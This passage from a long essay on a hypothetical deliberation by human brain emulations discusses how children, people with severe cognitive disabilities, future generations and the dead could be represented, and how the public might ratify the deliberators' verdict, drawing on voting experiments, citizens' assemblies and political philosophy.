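A child can't consent to a scan that would kill her. Her parents can consent to medical treatment for her, but only because it is for her own good. If an eight-year-old had already died of an illness and her parents agreed to a scan, her emulation would turn 18 in less than four days at 1,000 times human speed. She would grow up inside the deliberation and learn most of what she knew about life from the deliberators, so her opinions would mainly reflect what they had taught her. If the operators stopped her brain from developing, she would remain eight for a century, which would be cruel.

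Adults have to speak for children. *Promoting Intergenerational Justice Through Participatory Practices* describes a view that counts today's children among future generations, partly because both need other people to represent them. But children have parents who know them, and will eventually be able to speak for themselves.

Courts sometimes appoint a guardian to speak for a child, for instance when her parents are fighting over custody. A deliberator could do the same for all children, if she knew what was good for them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that a child has a right to an open future, meaning that adults shouldn't close off choices that she ought to make for herself when she grows up. A guardian could follow this rule without first settling what makes a good life. But the rule isn't neutral. Sri's neighbours want their children to grow up as Muslims, and a guardian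 who tried to keep every religious option open would be taking sides against them.

Parents could also cast extra votes for their children. This is called Demeny voting, after the demographer Paul Demeny, who objected to leaving children without a vote for 18 years. According to Surf Wiki's *Demeny voting*, parents who disagree could split the child's vote under some versions. *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* (2020) gives an early example from Tunisia and Morocco, where, between the world wars, the French authorities gave a second vote to fathers of four or more children. It also cites a Japanese survey in which 68% of parents with children under voting age approved of Demeny voting, compared with 32% of parents with older children and 45% of adults without children. Arguments about fairness may not close this gap. In a survey of a thousand Hungarians, Janky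 found that such arguments made younger voters more sensitive to young people's political rights but didn't persuade the middle-aged or the elderly.

Schemmel points out in *Votes for kids* that proxy votes for children exclude nobody, unlike proposals to take votes away from the old. But proxy votes could shift a lot of power in a small group. There are about 42 children for every 100 adults, so a group of 100 would need 42 extra votes. If 25 of the members were parents, about the same proportion as among the cryonicists in Marty's survey, their share of the vote would rise from 25% to 47%.

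Parents may not vote as their children would. Stephanopoulos, in *Give Young Adults the Vote*, cites surveys in which 70% of Americans aged 13 to 17 wanted the government to do more to solve problems, compared with an average of 51% across four older generations. The figures for those who thought same-sex marriage was good for society were 48% and 31%. He would give children's votes to adults under 30, whose views usually differ from teenagers' by only a few points. In a neighbourhood with 150 children and 100 young adults, each young adult would cast 2.5 votes, including their own. But the surveys included no one under 13, so they provide little evidence of what a four-year-old needs.

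Giving parents extra votes to cast for their children might change how they cast their own. *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* describes an online experiment in which parents voted on how much of their money to donate to organisations that help future generations. When everyone had one vote, women with children under voting age favoured larger donations than the others. The difference disappeared when they received a second vote to cast for their children.

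Every deliberator was once a child, so the group could also rely on memory. But someone scanned at 50 would be recalling a childhood forty years past, and after another subjective century she might hardly remember it. The operators could instead store the scan of a willing 18-year-old and start a fresh copy whenever a question about children came up. Her memories would be recent, and they would also be up to date, since only weeks would have passed outside.

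Older children could contribute without being scanned. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations (2024) proposes letting citizens of any age register to vote when they feel ready. The operators could pause the deliberators and ask any child who wanted to answer, which would show what a 12-year-old thinks more directly than asking a proxy.

### People who may never be able to decide

Some adults also can't consent to a scan or follow the argument, because of severe dementia, a brain injury or a profound intellectual disability. Courts have developed two standards for deciding on their behalf. Under substituted judgement, a proxy tries to decide as the person would have decided if able. An English judge reasoned this way in 1816, when he allowed payments to relatives from the estate of a man with a mental illness. Under the best-interests standard, the proxy chooses what is best for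 the person.

Substituted judgement makes most sense for somebody who once had views on the matter. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts applied it to Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia who had been profoundly disabled all his life. The court asked what he would choose if he were competent but took his disability into account. It upheld a decision to withhold chemotherapy. Critics objected that the question had no answer, because he had never had the kind of values the court was trying to reconstruct.

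Proxies also make mistakes about people they know well. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in which relatives and other proxies predicted which treatments a patient would want. The proxies were right about 68% of the time. It would surely be harder to predict what a man with dementia would once have thought about settling the galaxy.

The best-interests standard suits lifelong disability better, since pain and loneliness are bad for people whether or not they can say so. But the result depends heavily on who the proxy is. A deliberator who has never known anyone with a profound disability may assume that such lives are barely worth living and recommend a future without them. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha was born with severe cognitive disabilities, has written about the joy and affection in her daughter's life that outsiders overlook. A long-time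 carer would probably be a better proxy than a cleverer person without that experience.

In 2014 a United Nations committee on disability rights rejected both standards. It wanted states to help people act on their will and preferences, and to look for the best interpretation of those preferences when people can't express them. Many people with milder disabilities could consent to a scan and argue for themselves with some help, so a competence test for deliberators shouldn't exclude them.

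### Why nobody can ask future people what they want

What future people will want depends partly on what the deliberators decide, so a proxy for them can't simply predict their wishes. Suppose the group has to choose between settling other planets and staying on Earth. Whichever it chooses, 90% of the people alive a thousand years later might be glad of the choice, so the deliberators can't use that approval to decide between the two. If later approval were enough to justify a plan, the safest plan would be to brainwash every later generation into supporting it.

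The decision also affects which people will exist, an effect the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, practically no one alive would have existed under a different policy.

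Suppose a policy uses up natural resources, so that people two hundred years later have poorer lives that are still worth living. The policy hasn't made those people worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It is awkward for a proxy, who would normally object to a policy by pointing to the people it harms.

Parfit still thought such a policy was wrong. He suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if they have worse lives than the people who would have lived instead. This principle doesn't cover decisions that change how many people there will be, and settling other planets could change the number by trillions. Parfit spent decades looking for a more general theory, and philosophers still disagree about what that theory should be.

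A proxy can partly represent whoever is alive in 2300 without knowing who they will be. They will want clean water, freedom from pain and some ability to change course. But the deliberators can learn little from this about whether those people should believe in God.

### Experiments with imaginary future people

Economists in Japan have tested whether it helps to have somebody speak for people who don't exist yet. In an approach called Future Design, some living people take the part of an imaginary future generation. Saijo (2019) recalls in *Future Design* that after proposing the approach, he learned that the Iroquois were said to decide such matters from the perspective of the seventh generation to come.

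In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) divided 180 Japanese students into 12 chains, each with five groups of three. The first group in a chain had ten minutes to agree on taking either 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group. If it took the smaller sum, the next group had the same options. If every group took the larger sum, the fifth would get nothing.

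In seven of the chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the groups that came later, although that member's pay still depended on what the current group took. Of the 35 groups with such a speaker, 21 (60%) chose the smaller sum, compared with 7 of the 25 other groups (28%). By the end, 54% of the speakers' companions who expressed a preference also favoured the smaller sum, compared with 28% of people in groups without a speaker.

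The speaker made the most difference in groups that weren't already generous. The students also filled in a questionnaire about sharing money with others, which identified the habitual sharers. Among groups where at least one of the three students was not a habitual sharer, 13 of the 21 with a speaker chose the smaller sum, and none of the nine without one did. When all three were habitual sharers, the speaker made no clear difference.

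The experiment was small, and the 60 decisions weren't fully independent, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that the students may have wanted to please the professors running the experiment, and that they had seen the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room. Most importantly for a long reflection, the speakers knew exactly what later groups wanted, which was more money.

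Giving people extra votes to cast for future generations seems to help less than having someone speak for those generations. *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* used a similar game with 144 students who voted individually, without discussion. The smaller sum won about 9% of the time under ordinary voting, 15% when one member of each group had an extra vote for later groups, and 17% when all three did. The paper also describes an earlier experiment, *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* (2019), in which a proxy vote didn't help. Some people who would otherwise have voted for equal shares took more for themselves when someone else held the vote for the future, perhaps because they felt that the future was now that person's responsibility.

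Results outside Japanese universities are mixed. *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2017) proposes that competitive modern societies weaken people's concern for later generations. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that imaginary future generations had a significant effect in rural Bangladesh but little in its cities. The paper also describes a survey of 950 people in Taiwan, in which imagining future generations made people 11% more likely to choose a carbon tax over the existing policy, though choosing the tax in the survey did not require them to pay it.

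A Japanese municipality has also used Future Design, as described in *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017). Such projects test whether ordinary residents can take the role of future people, but nobody can ask the people of 2060 whether the residents represented them well.

### Officials who speak for the future

Some countries have appointed an official to speak for future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review how public bodies make decisions and recommend changes. A body that rejects a recommendation must publicly explain why, but the commissioner can't block its decisions. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so it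 is hard to tell how much difference she made.

Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints, tell polluters to stop and take cases to court. In 2012 the government merged the office into that of the general ombudsman and left a deputy with weaker powers. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 who could delay a bill by asking for time to write an opinion on it. When his term ended in 2006, the parliament didn't replace him.

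These are only three cases, but it is worrying that the two offices with more power to obstruct lasted about five years or less. The people these offices protected couldn't vote to keep them. A majority of deliberators could likewise abolish a seat for future people, and they would have a century to tire of whoever held it. The seat would therefore need to be protected by a rule that the deliberators can't change themselves.

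### Whether the dead still have interests

Edmund Burke described society in 1790 as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Philosophers disagree about whether the dead have any interests left to represent.

Feinberg thought that events after a person's death can harm her. If someone spreads lies about a woman and she never finds out, he has still harmed her, because she had an interest in her reputation. If he spreads the lies after her death, the only difference is that she can't find out. One objection is that she no longer exists to suffer the harm. George Pitcher answered in 1984 that the victim is the woman as she was when alive. In his example, if the world ends during the next president's term, the current president is already the second to last. The later event makes this true without changing the past. In the same way, if humanity abandons a cause the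 woman worked for, then she spent her life on a cause that would fail.

Joan Callahan argued in 1987 that the dead cannot be wronged. We feel that they can, she thought, because we picture them as they were when alive. Any good reason to carry out a dead man's wishes must come from something else, such as the claims of his heirs or the value of what he wanted done. On her view, the deliberators would not need a representative of the dead, though they would need good historians.

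Even if Feinberg and Pitcher are right, the dead have a stake only in things that can still go well or badly, such as their descendants, their faith or their graves. Many of their wishes also rested on beliefs that may have been false. A farmer in 1300 who wanted his descendants to remain Christian may have wanted it only because he thought they would otherwise go to hell. To honour his wish properly, a proxy would have to work out what he would have wanted if he had doubted that hell existed. The proxy would have little evidence for this substituted judgement, since the farmer probably couldn't write.

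### Whose traces survive

Written records cover very few of the dead. By PRB's estimates, about 9 billion people were born before 8000 BCE, thousands of years before anyone invented writing, and about 102 billion before 1850. By common estimates, only about one adult in eight could read around 1820. Surviving texts therefore mostly record the views of priests, rulers and wealthy men. They also favour the winners of conflicts. Much of what historians know about the Cathars, a medieval Christian movement that the Church destroyed, comes from the people who persecuted them.

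Traditions preserve something of people who couldn't write but taught their children prayers, songs and customs. However, each generation changes what it receives, and conquerors wiped out many traditions. A living believer could act as a surrogate for earlier members of her faith, but a Catholic deliberator would disagree with many medieval Catholics about burning heretics, and no believers are left to speak for the people who worshipped the gods of Carthage.

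Preserved brains might be better evidence, if they are intact enough to scan, because an emulation could answer questions the original person never wrote about. But there is only one cryonics patient for every 270 million people who have died. Most of them are men who died recently in rich countries, so their emulations could tell the group a little about the late twentieth century but nothing about life in ancient Egypt.

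### Seats, instructions and limits

The organisers could reserve seats for people who speak for the absent, instruct every deliberator to consider them, or limit what the group can do irreversibly. Each works better for some of the absent than for others:

| | Reserved seats | An instruction to everyone | Limits on irreversible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Work fairly well if very young adults hold them | Helps, since everyone has been a child | Work well, because children grow up |
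| People with severe cognitive disabilities | Work fairly well if experienced carers hold them | Weak if few members have known such a person | Help little, because many will always need a proxy |
| Future people | Help with basic needs but not with values | Helps with basic needs but not with values | Work well if waiting is safe |
| The dead | Favour traditions that survived | Weak, because members can imagine that the dead agree with them | Preserve their traces but can't let them speak |

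Telling every deliberator to consider future people avoids the danger that the group leaves this to one member. Kuo and colleagues describe an experiment in which each participant first made requests of the present generation as a member of the next one, then returned to the present and decided. This made participants 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option. Nobody knows whether the exercise would still work on the thousandth repetition. The deliberators could take turns speaking for future people, so that someone always had that role but the others didn't forget about it.

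Limits on irreversible decisions depend less on anyone's ability to imagine what absent people would want. Suppose a step is equally likely to turn out well, with a value of 10, or badly, with a value of −8. Taking it now has an average value of 1. If the group could wait until it knew which outcome to expect, and take the step only if it would turn out well, the average value would be 5 minus whatever is lost by waiting. Waiting is better as long as that loss is less than 4. Wyeth's fear of uncontrolled AI is a reason to think the loss could sometimes be much larger.

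The group couldn't avoid every irreversible effect, since even waiting changes who will be born. The rule would therefore need to list the few steps it covers, such as giving one faction permanent power, making later generations unable to change their values, or destroying the last record of a culture. The waiting period should run in calendar years, not the deliberators' subjective years. Eighteen years would be long enough for every child alive today to grow up, although there would be about as many new children by then. It would be too long for a disabled man who is in pain now and can't ask for help, so the rule shouldn't delay decisions about his care.

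## Putting the verdict to the people who were not scanned

A waiting period before an irreversible step would also leave time to ask the public about it. The deliberators would recommend a plan, and everyone else would vote to accept it, reject it or send it back for more work. Such a vote, which political scientists call ratification, doesn't require the deliberators to resemble humanity, since a plan from ten unusual people could still win the support of billions.

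### What a vote can repair

The public would not have chosen the deliberators and could not dismiss them. A vote on their plan would partly make up for this. If most voters accepted the plan, it would have an authorisation that the owners of the scanners could not give. Needing the public's approval would also give the deliberators a reason to explain themselves.

A vote doesn't correct a biased choice of options, as the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978. Suppose people differ about how much of the galaxy to settle, on a scale from 0 to 10, and rejecting the deliberators' proposal means settling nothing. The middle voter wants 4 and dislikes too much settlement as strongly as too little. She would accept 7 because it is 3 points from her ideal, while 0 is 4 points away. Deliberators who wanted 10 could therefore propose 7 and win, even though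 a majority would choose 4 over 7.

Voters could send the plan back and ask for 4. But if the next vote came six months later, the deliberators would have lived another 500 years and might return with an entirely different plan. The operators could also keep holding votes until people got tired of saying no, so the rules should limit how often they can hold one.

Children couldn't vote, and some governments would ban the ballot or rig it. In a symposium introduced by Mansbridge on Hélène Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Daniela Cammack argues that not taking part shows people are content with others' decisions only if everyone who wanted to take part could have done so. If half of the world's 5.75 billion adults voted and 60% of them approved the plan, only 21% of humanity would have approved it.

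### Whether outsiders would defer blindly

Landemore would give ordinary people chosen by lottery the power to make laws. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that this would require everyone else to defer blindly. In a reply to critics, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she explains that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. Someone who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who knows nothing about pensions can follow a party that shares his values without doing so.

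Lafont doesn't think it helps that the group once mirrored the public. As she argued in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory* (2017), a sample that mirrors the public also contains the public's disagreements. The group usually still has a majority and a minority after the discussion, and both have heard the same evidence. Someone who wasn't there can't tell which side she would have joined. The members have also become more like experts than like her, so they can't claim power both for what they have learned and for resembling the public.

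Mansbridge suggested that deference isn't blind if citizens authorise a body and can withdraw their permission. Lafont answers that people could authorise a dictator on the same terms and still not live in a democracy. So one worldwide vote to set up the deliberation would not satisfy her, though a vote on the verdict might, but only if people judge it for themselves.

Some voters would simply follow the deliberators' recommendation. Lafont imagines such voters raising support for a proposal from 65% to 80%, which gives a misleading impression of agreement. Support would rise that much if about 43% of voters followed the recommendation and the rest split 65 to 35. They could also reverse a result. If a quarter of voters follow the deliberators, a proposal the deliberators recommend needs the support of just over a third of everyone else to win a majority.

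Landemore expects the proposals of lottery-chosen assemblies to be closer to what the public wants than those of elected parliaments, which contain far too many rich, educated men. But in the symposium, she says that her system needs referendums to be legitimate, so she and Lafont disagree less than their books suggest. Emulation makes the referendums more important because people are much less likely to get a seat. In a small country with many assemblies, people might hope to serve eventually, but with 100 seats for all of humanity, each person's chance is one in 82 million.

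Fishkin would probably reply that deference isn't blind when the group can explain what changed its mind. He also asks whether we would trust a jury's vote more before the trial or after it. In a deliberative poll in Japan in 2011, support for privatising pensions fell from 69% to 29% after participants considered the risk of investing their own retirement money. Fishkin's reply is a good one when the reason is this simple, since anyone in Japan could understand it in a minute. But then the government could explain it to everyone and let them decide, which is what Lafont wants.

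### How voters have treated assemblies' proposals

In 2004, an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia recommended a new voting system by 146 votes to 7. The 2005 ballot paper identified the system as the assembly's recommendation, according to the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Final report*. The Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *2018 - Electoral Referendum* records that 57.7% of voters said yes, just short of the 60% the law required. In a second vote on the same system in 2009, 39.1% voted yes.

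The political scientist Christopher Achen cites an observer who described the first campaign as a public "silence", and points out that support fell when voters heard more. Surveys from the time suggest that some people backed the system mainly because they trusted an assembly of ordinary citizens. The first result may therefore include some of the blind support that worries Lafont. Other things had also changed by 2009, so comparing the two votes can't show whether it does.

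Ireland's assembly on abortion came closer to the public's view. In 2017, 87% of its members voted against keeping the constitutional ban in full, and 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban. The referendum was only on whether parliament could legislate on abortion. Achen says this was because politicians thought the assembly's detailed proposals were unlikely to pass. He adds that polls already showed a majority for change, and that politicians used the assembly to avoid blame for defying the Catholic Church. Landemore replies that the politicians had lacked the courage to act without the assembly. Both may be right, but the case is little evidence of whether an assembly can persuade the public to accept an unfamiliar conclusion, which a long reflection might require.

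In March 2024, about 68% of Irish voters rejected a constitutional amendment on the family and 74% rejected one on care. An assembly on gender equality had recommended extending the constitution's protection of the family beyond marriage, and replacing a passage about women's duties in the home with an obligation on the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government worded the amendments differently. Its family amendment referred to "durable relationships", which it struggled to define. Its care amendment covered only care within families, and said the state would "strive" to support it.

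We can't tell from this how the assembly's own wording would have done. Some voters thought the care amendment too weak, while others opposed any change or distrusted the government. The deliberators would also depend on whoever turned their conclusions into a ballot question. They could write it themselves, but after centuries apart they might not realise which of their words other people no longer understood.

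### When people accept a decision they didn't make

In a series of experiments, the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that people's acceptance of a decision depended more on whether they liked the outcome than on how the decision was made. People would therefore find it hard to accept a vote that went against their deepest beliefs, however fair it was.

Who the members are also seems to affect whether outsiders accept an assembly's verdict. In *How minipublics can help democracy*, Van Dijk, Pow and Marien draw on their survey in Northern Ireland about an assembly on the region's constitutional future. People who saw the members as like themselves were more likely to accept the outcome, even when the researchers controlled for whether it suited them. This is a correlation, so trust in the assembly may have made its members seem more like them. Lafont points out that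 respondents wanted more than ordinary people as members. They wanted members who shared the trait that mattered most for the issue, and they also wanted members from the opposing camp.

Pow's *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public* describes another Northern Irish experiment, in which changing how an assembly was selected had no overall effect on its perceived legitimacy, though individuals reacted differently. But in an experiment with 1,308 people, the political scientist Micha Germann found that involving a mini-public could make a decision seem much more legitimate, and that even small biases in its membership mattered. People may care less about the lottery than about who ends up taking part. If so, a group with too few religious members would lose much of its appeal, even if the organisers had run the lottery perfectly and believers had refused to join.

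None of these studies covered emulations. A neighbour who hears Sri talk about the rice harvest might see Sri as a member of her own community, or as a program imitating a woman she used to know.

Putting plans to a public vote has risks too. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up*, warn that earlier research ignored the damage that might follow when authorities don't honour an assembly's recommendations. A public vote is a better reason to drop a recommendation than a minister's convenience, but people who had trusted the deliberators might still feel cheated.

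### Reasons that took a thousand years

If ten deliberators lived through a subjective millennium in one calendar year, and each wrote 1,000 words per subjective day, they would produce about 3.65 billion words. Someone who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need 83 years to read them all.

A summary would solve the problem of length but not of unfamiliarity. If someone had asked French villagers in 1026 to vote on religious toleration, a one-page summary could have told them that people of different faiths can live together in peace, but many would have concluded that its writers no longer cared about anyone's salvation. The deliberators' best reasons might sound just as wicked to us, and a summary wouldn't help us tell whether they were.

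Lafont argues that people make a decision their own only when they know how it fits with their other beliefs, so for her, trusting that the deliberators are right wouldn't be enough. For example, someone might permit gene editing of human embryos because it is harmless, or because its benefits outweigh its risks. Only the second reason commits her to accepting other risky treatments. A voter who knows only that the deliberators approve can obey their verdict, but she can't work out what else she should now believe.

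Living scientists could test the factual claims in the deliberators' argument, and software could check some of its logic. The deliberators could also list the few value judgements the plan depends on and say what they would recommend if each were wrong. Voters could then concentrate on those judgements, though the list might leave out assumptions the deliberators had come to share without noticing.

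The operators could also restart Sri from her template and give her ten subjective years to read the record and advise her neighbours. She would start out sharing their beliefs, so they would have more reason to follow her than to follow a majority of strangers. But if the record changed her mind too, the neighbours would have to decide whether to trust two Sris they no longer agreed with.

### Reporting back and moving in stages

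It would be better if the public followed the discussion from the start. But even monthly reports would each cover 83 years of it, and a report for every subjective decade would mean about two a week, which few people would read. The operators could instead pause the group for a month after each subjective decade to let people respond. A millennium of deliberation would then take a little over nine years, which seems a reasonable delay unless waiting is dangerous.

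Most people would still need someone to read the reports for them. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on a blog about choosing assemblies by lottery, suggests pairing such an assembly with an elected chamber so that the public can examine proposals before they become law. An elected body of unscanned people could similarly question the deliberators. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday on which citizens discuss the issues in small groups. A worldwide version before the vote would let far more people weigh the reasons for themselves.

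Deliberators could return to explain their reasons themselves. The operators could run Sri at human speed and let her neighbours question her by video. If her colleagues carried on without her, she would miss 19 years of discussion for every week she spent with the village, so the operators would have to pause them or send a copy of her. She would also have had centuries of practice at arguing and might charm people into agreeing, so members who were outvoted should come too.

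Another option is to approve a plan in stages. The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform wanted British Columbia to review its new voting system after a few elections. Likewise, a region could try the deliberators' plan for ten years before the rest of the world voted on it. People who couldn't follow the deliberators' argument could then judge the plan by its results. A trial works for new ways of owning land or raising children, but it can't show how a plan will turn out over a million years.

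### Higher thresholds and opting out

A higher threshold would make blind support less likely to decide the result. If a quarter of voters follow the deliberators, a two-thirds threshold requires 56% of everyone else to agree, so the plan can't pass unless most people who judged it for themselves support it. British Columbia also required majorities in at least 60% of its electoral districts, according to The Georgia Straight's *Large majority of B.C. residents vote against proportional representation in referendum*. A similar rule for world regions would stop a few populous countries from outvoting the rest. But a minority could then keep a bad status quo in place, as 42% of voters kept British Columbia's voting system.

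Groups that lose could also have a right to opt out. This would reduce the need for high thresholds, because fewer people would have to live under a plan they rejected. A religious community could keep its own schools and customs whatever the deliberators thought of them. But nobody can opt out of a decision to build one extremely powerful AI or to fill the galaxy with new minds, so those steps would still need very broad support.

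Opting out also raises the question of who decides for the group. In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children, since some of them might want to be pianists or astronauts. If Sri's village rejected the plan, a daughter who wanted to live under it would need the right to leave. The village would also need a fair share of whatever the plan produced, or it might be too poor to refuse.
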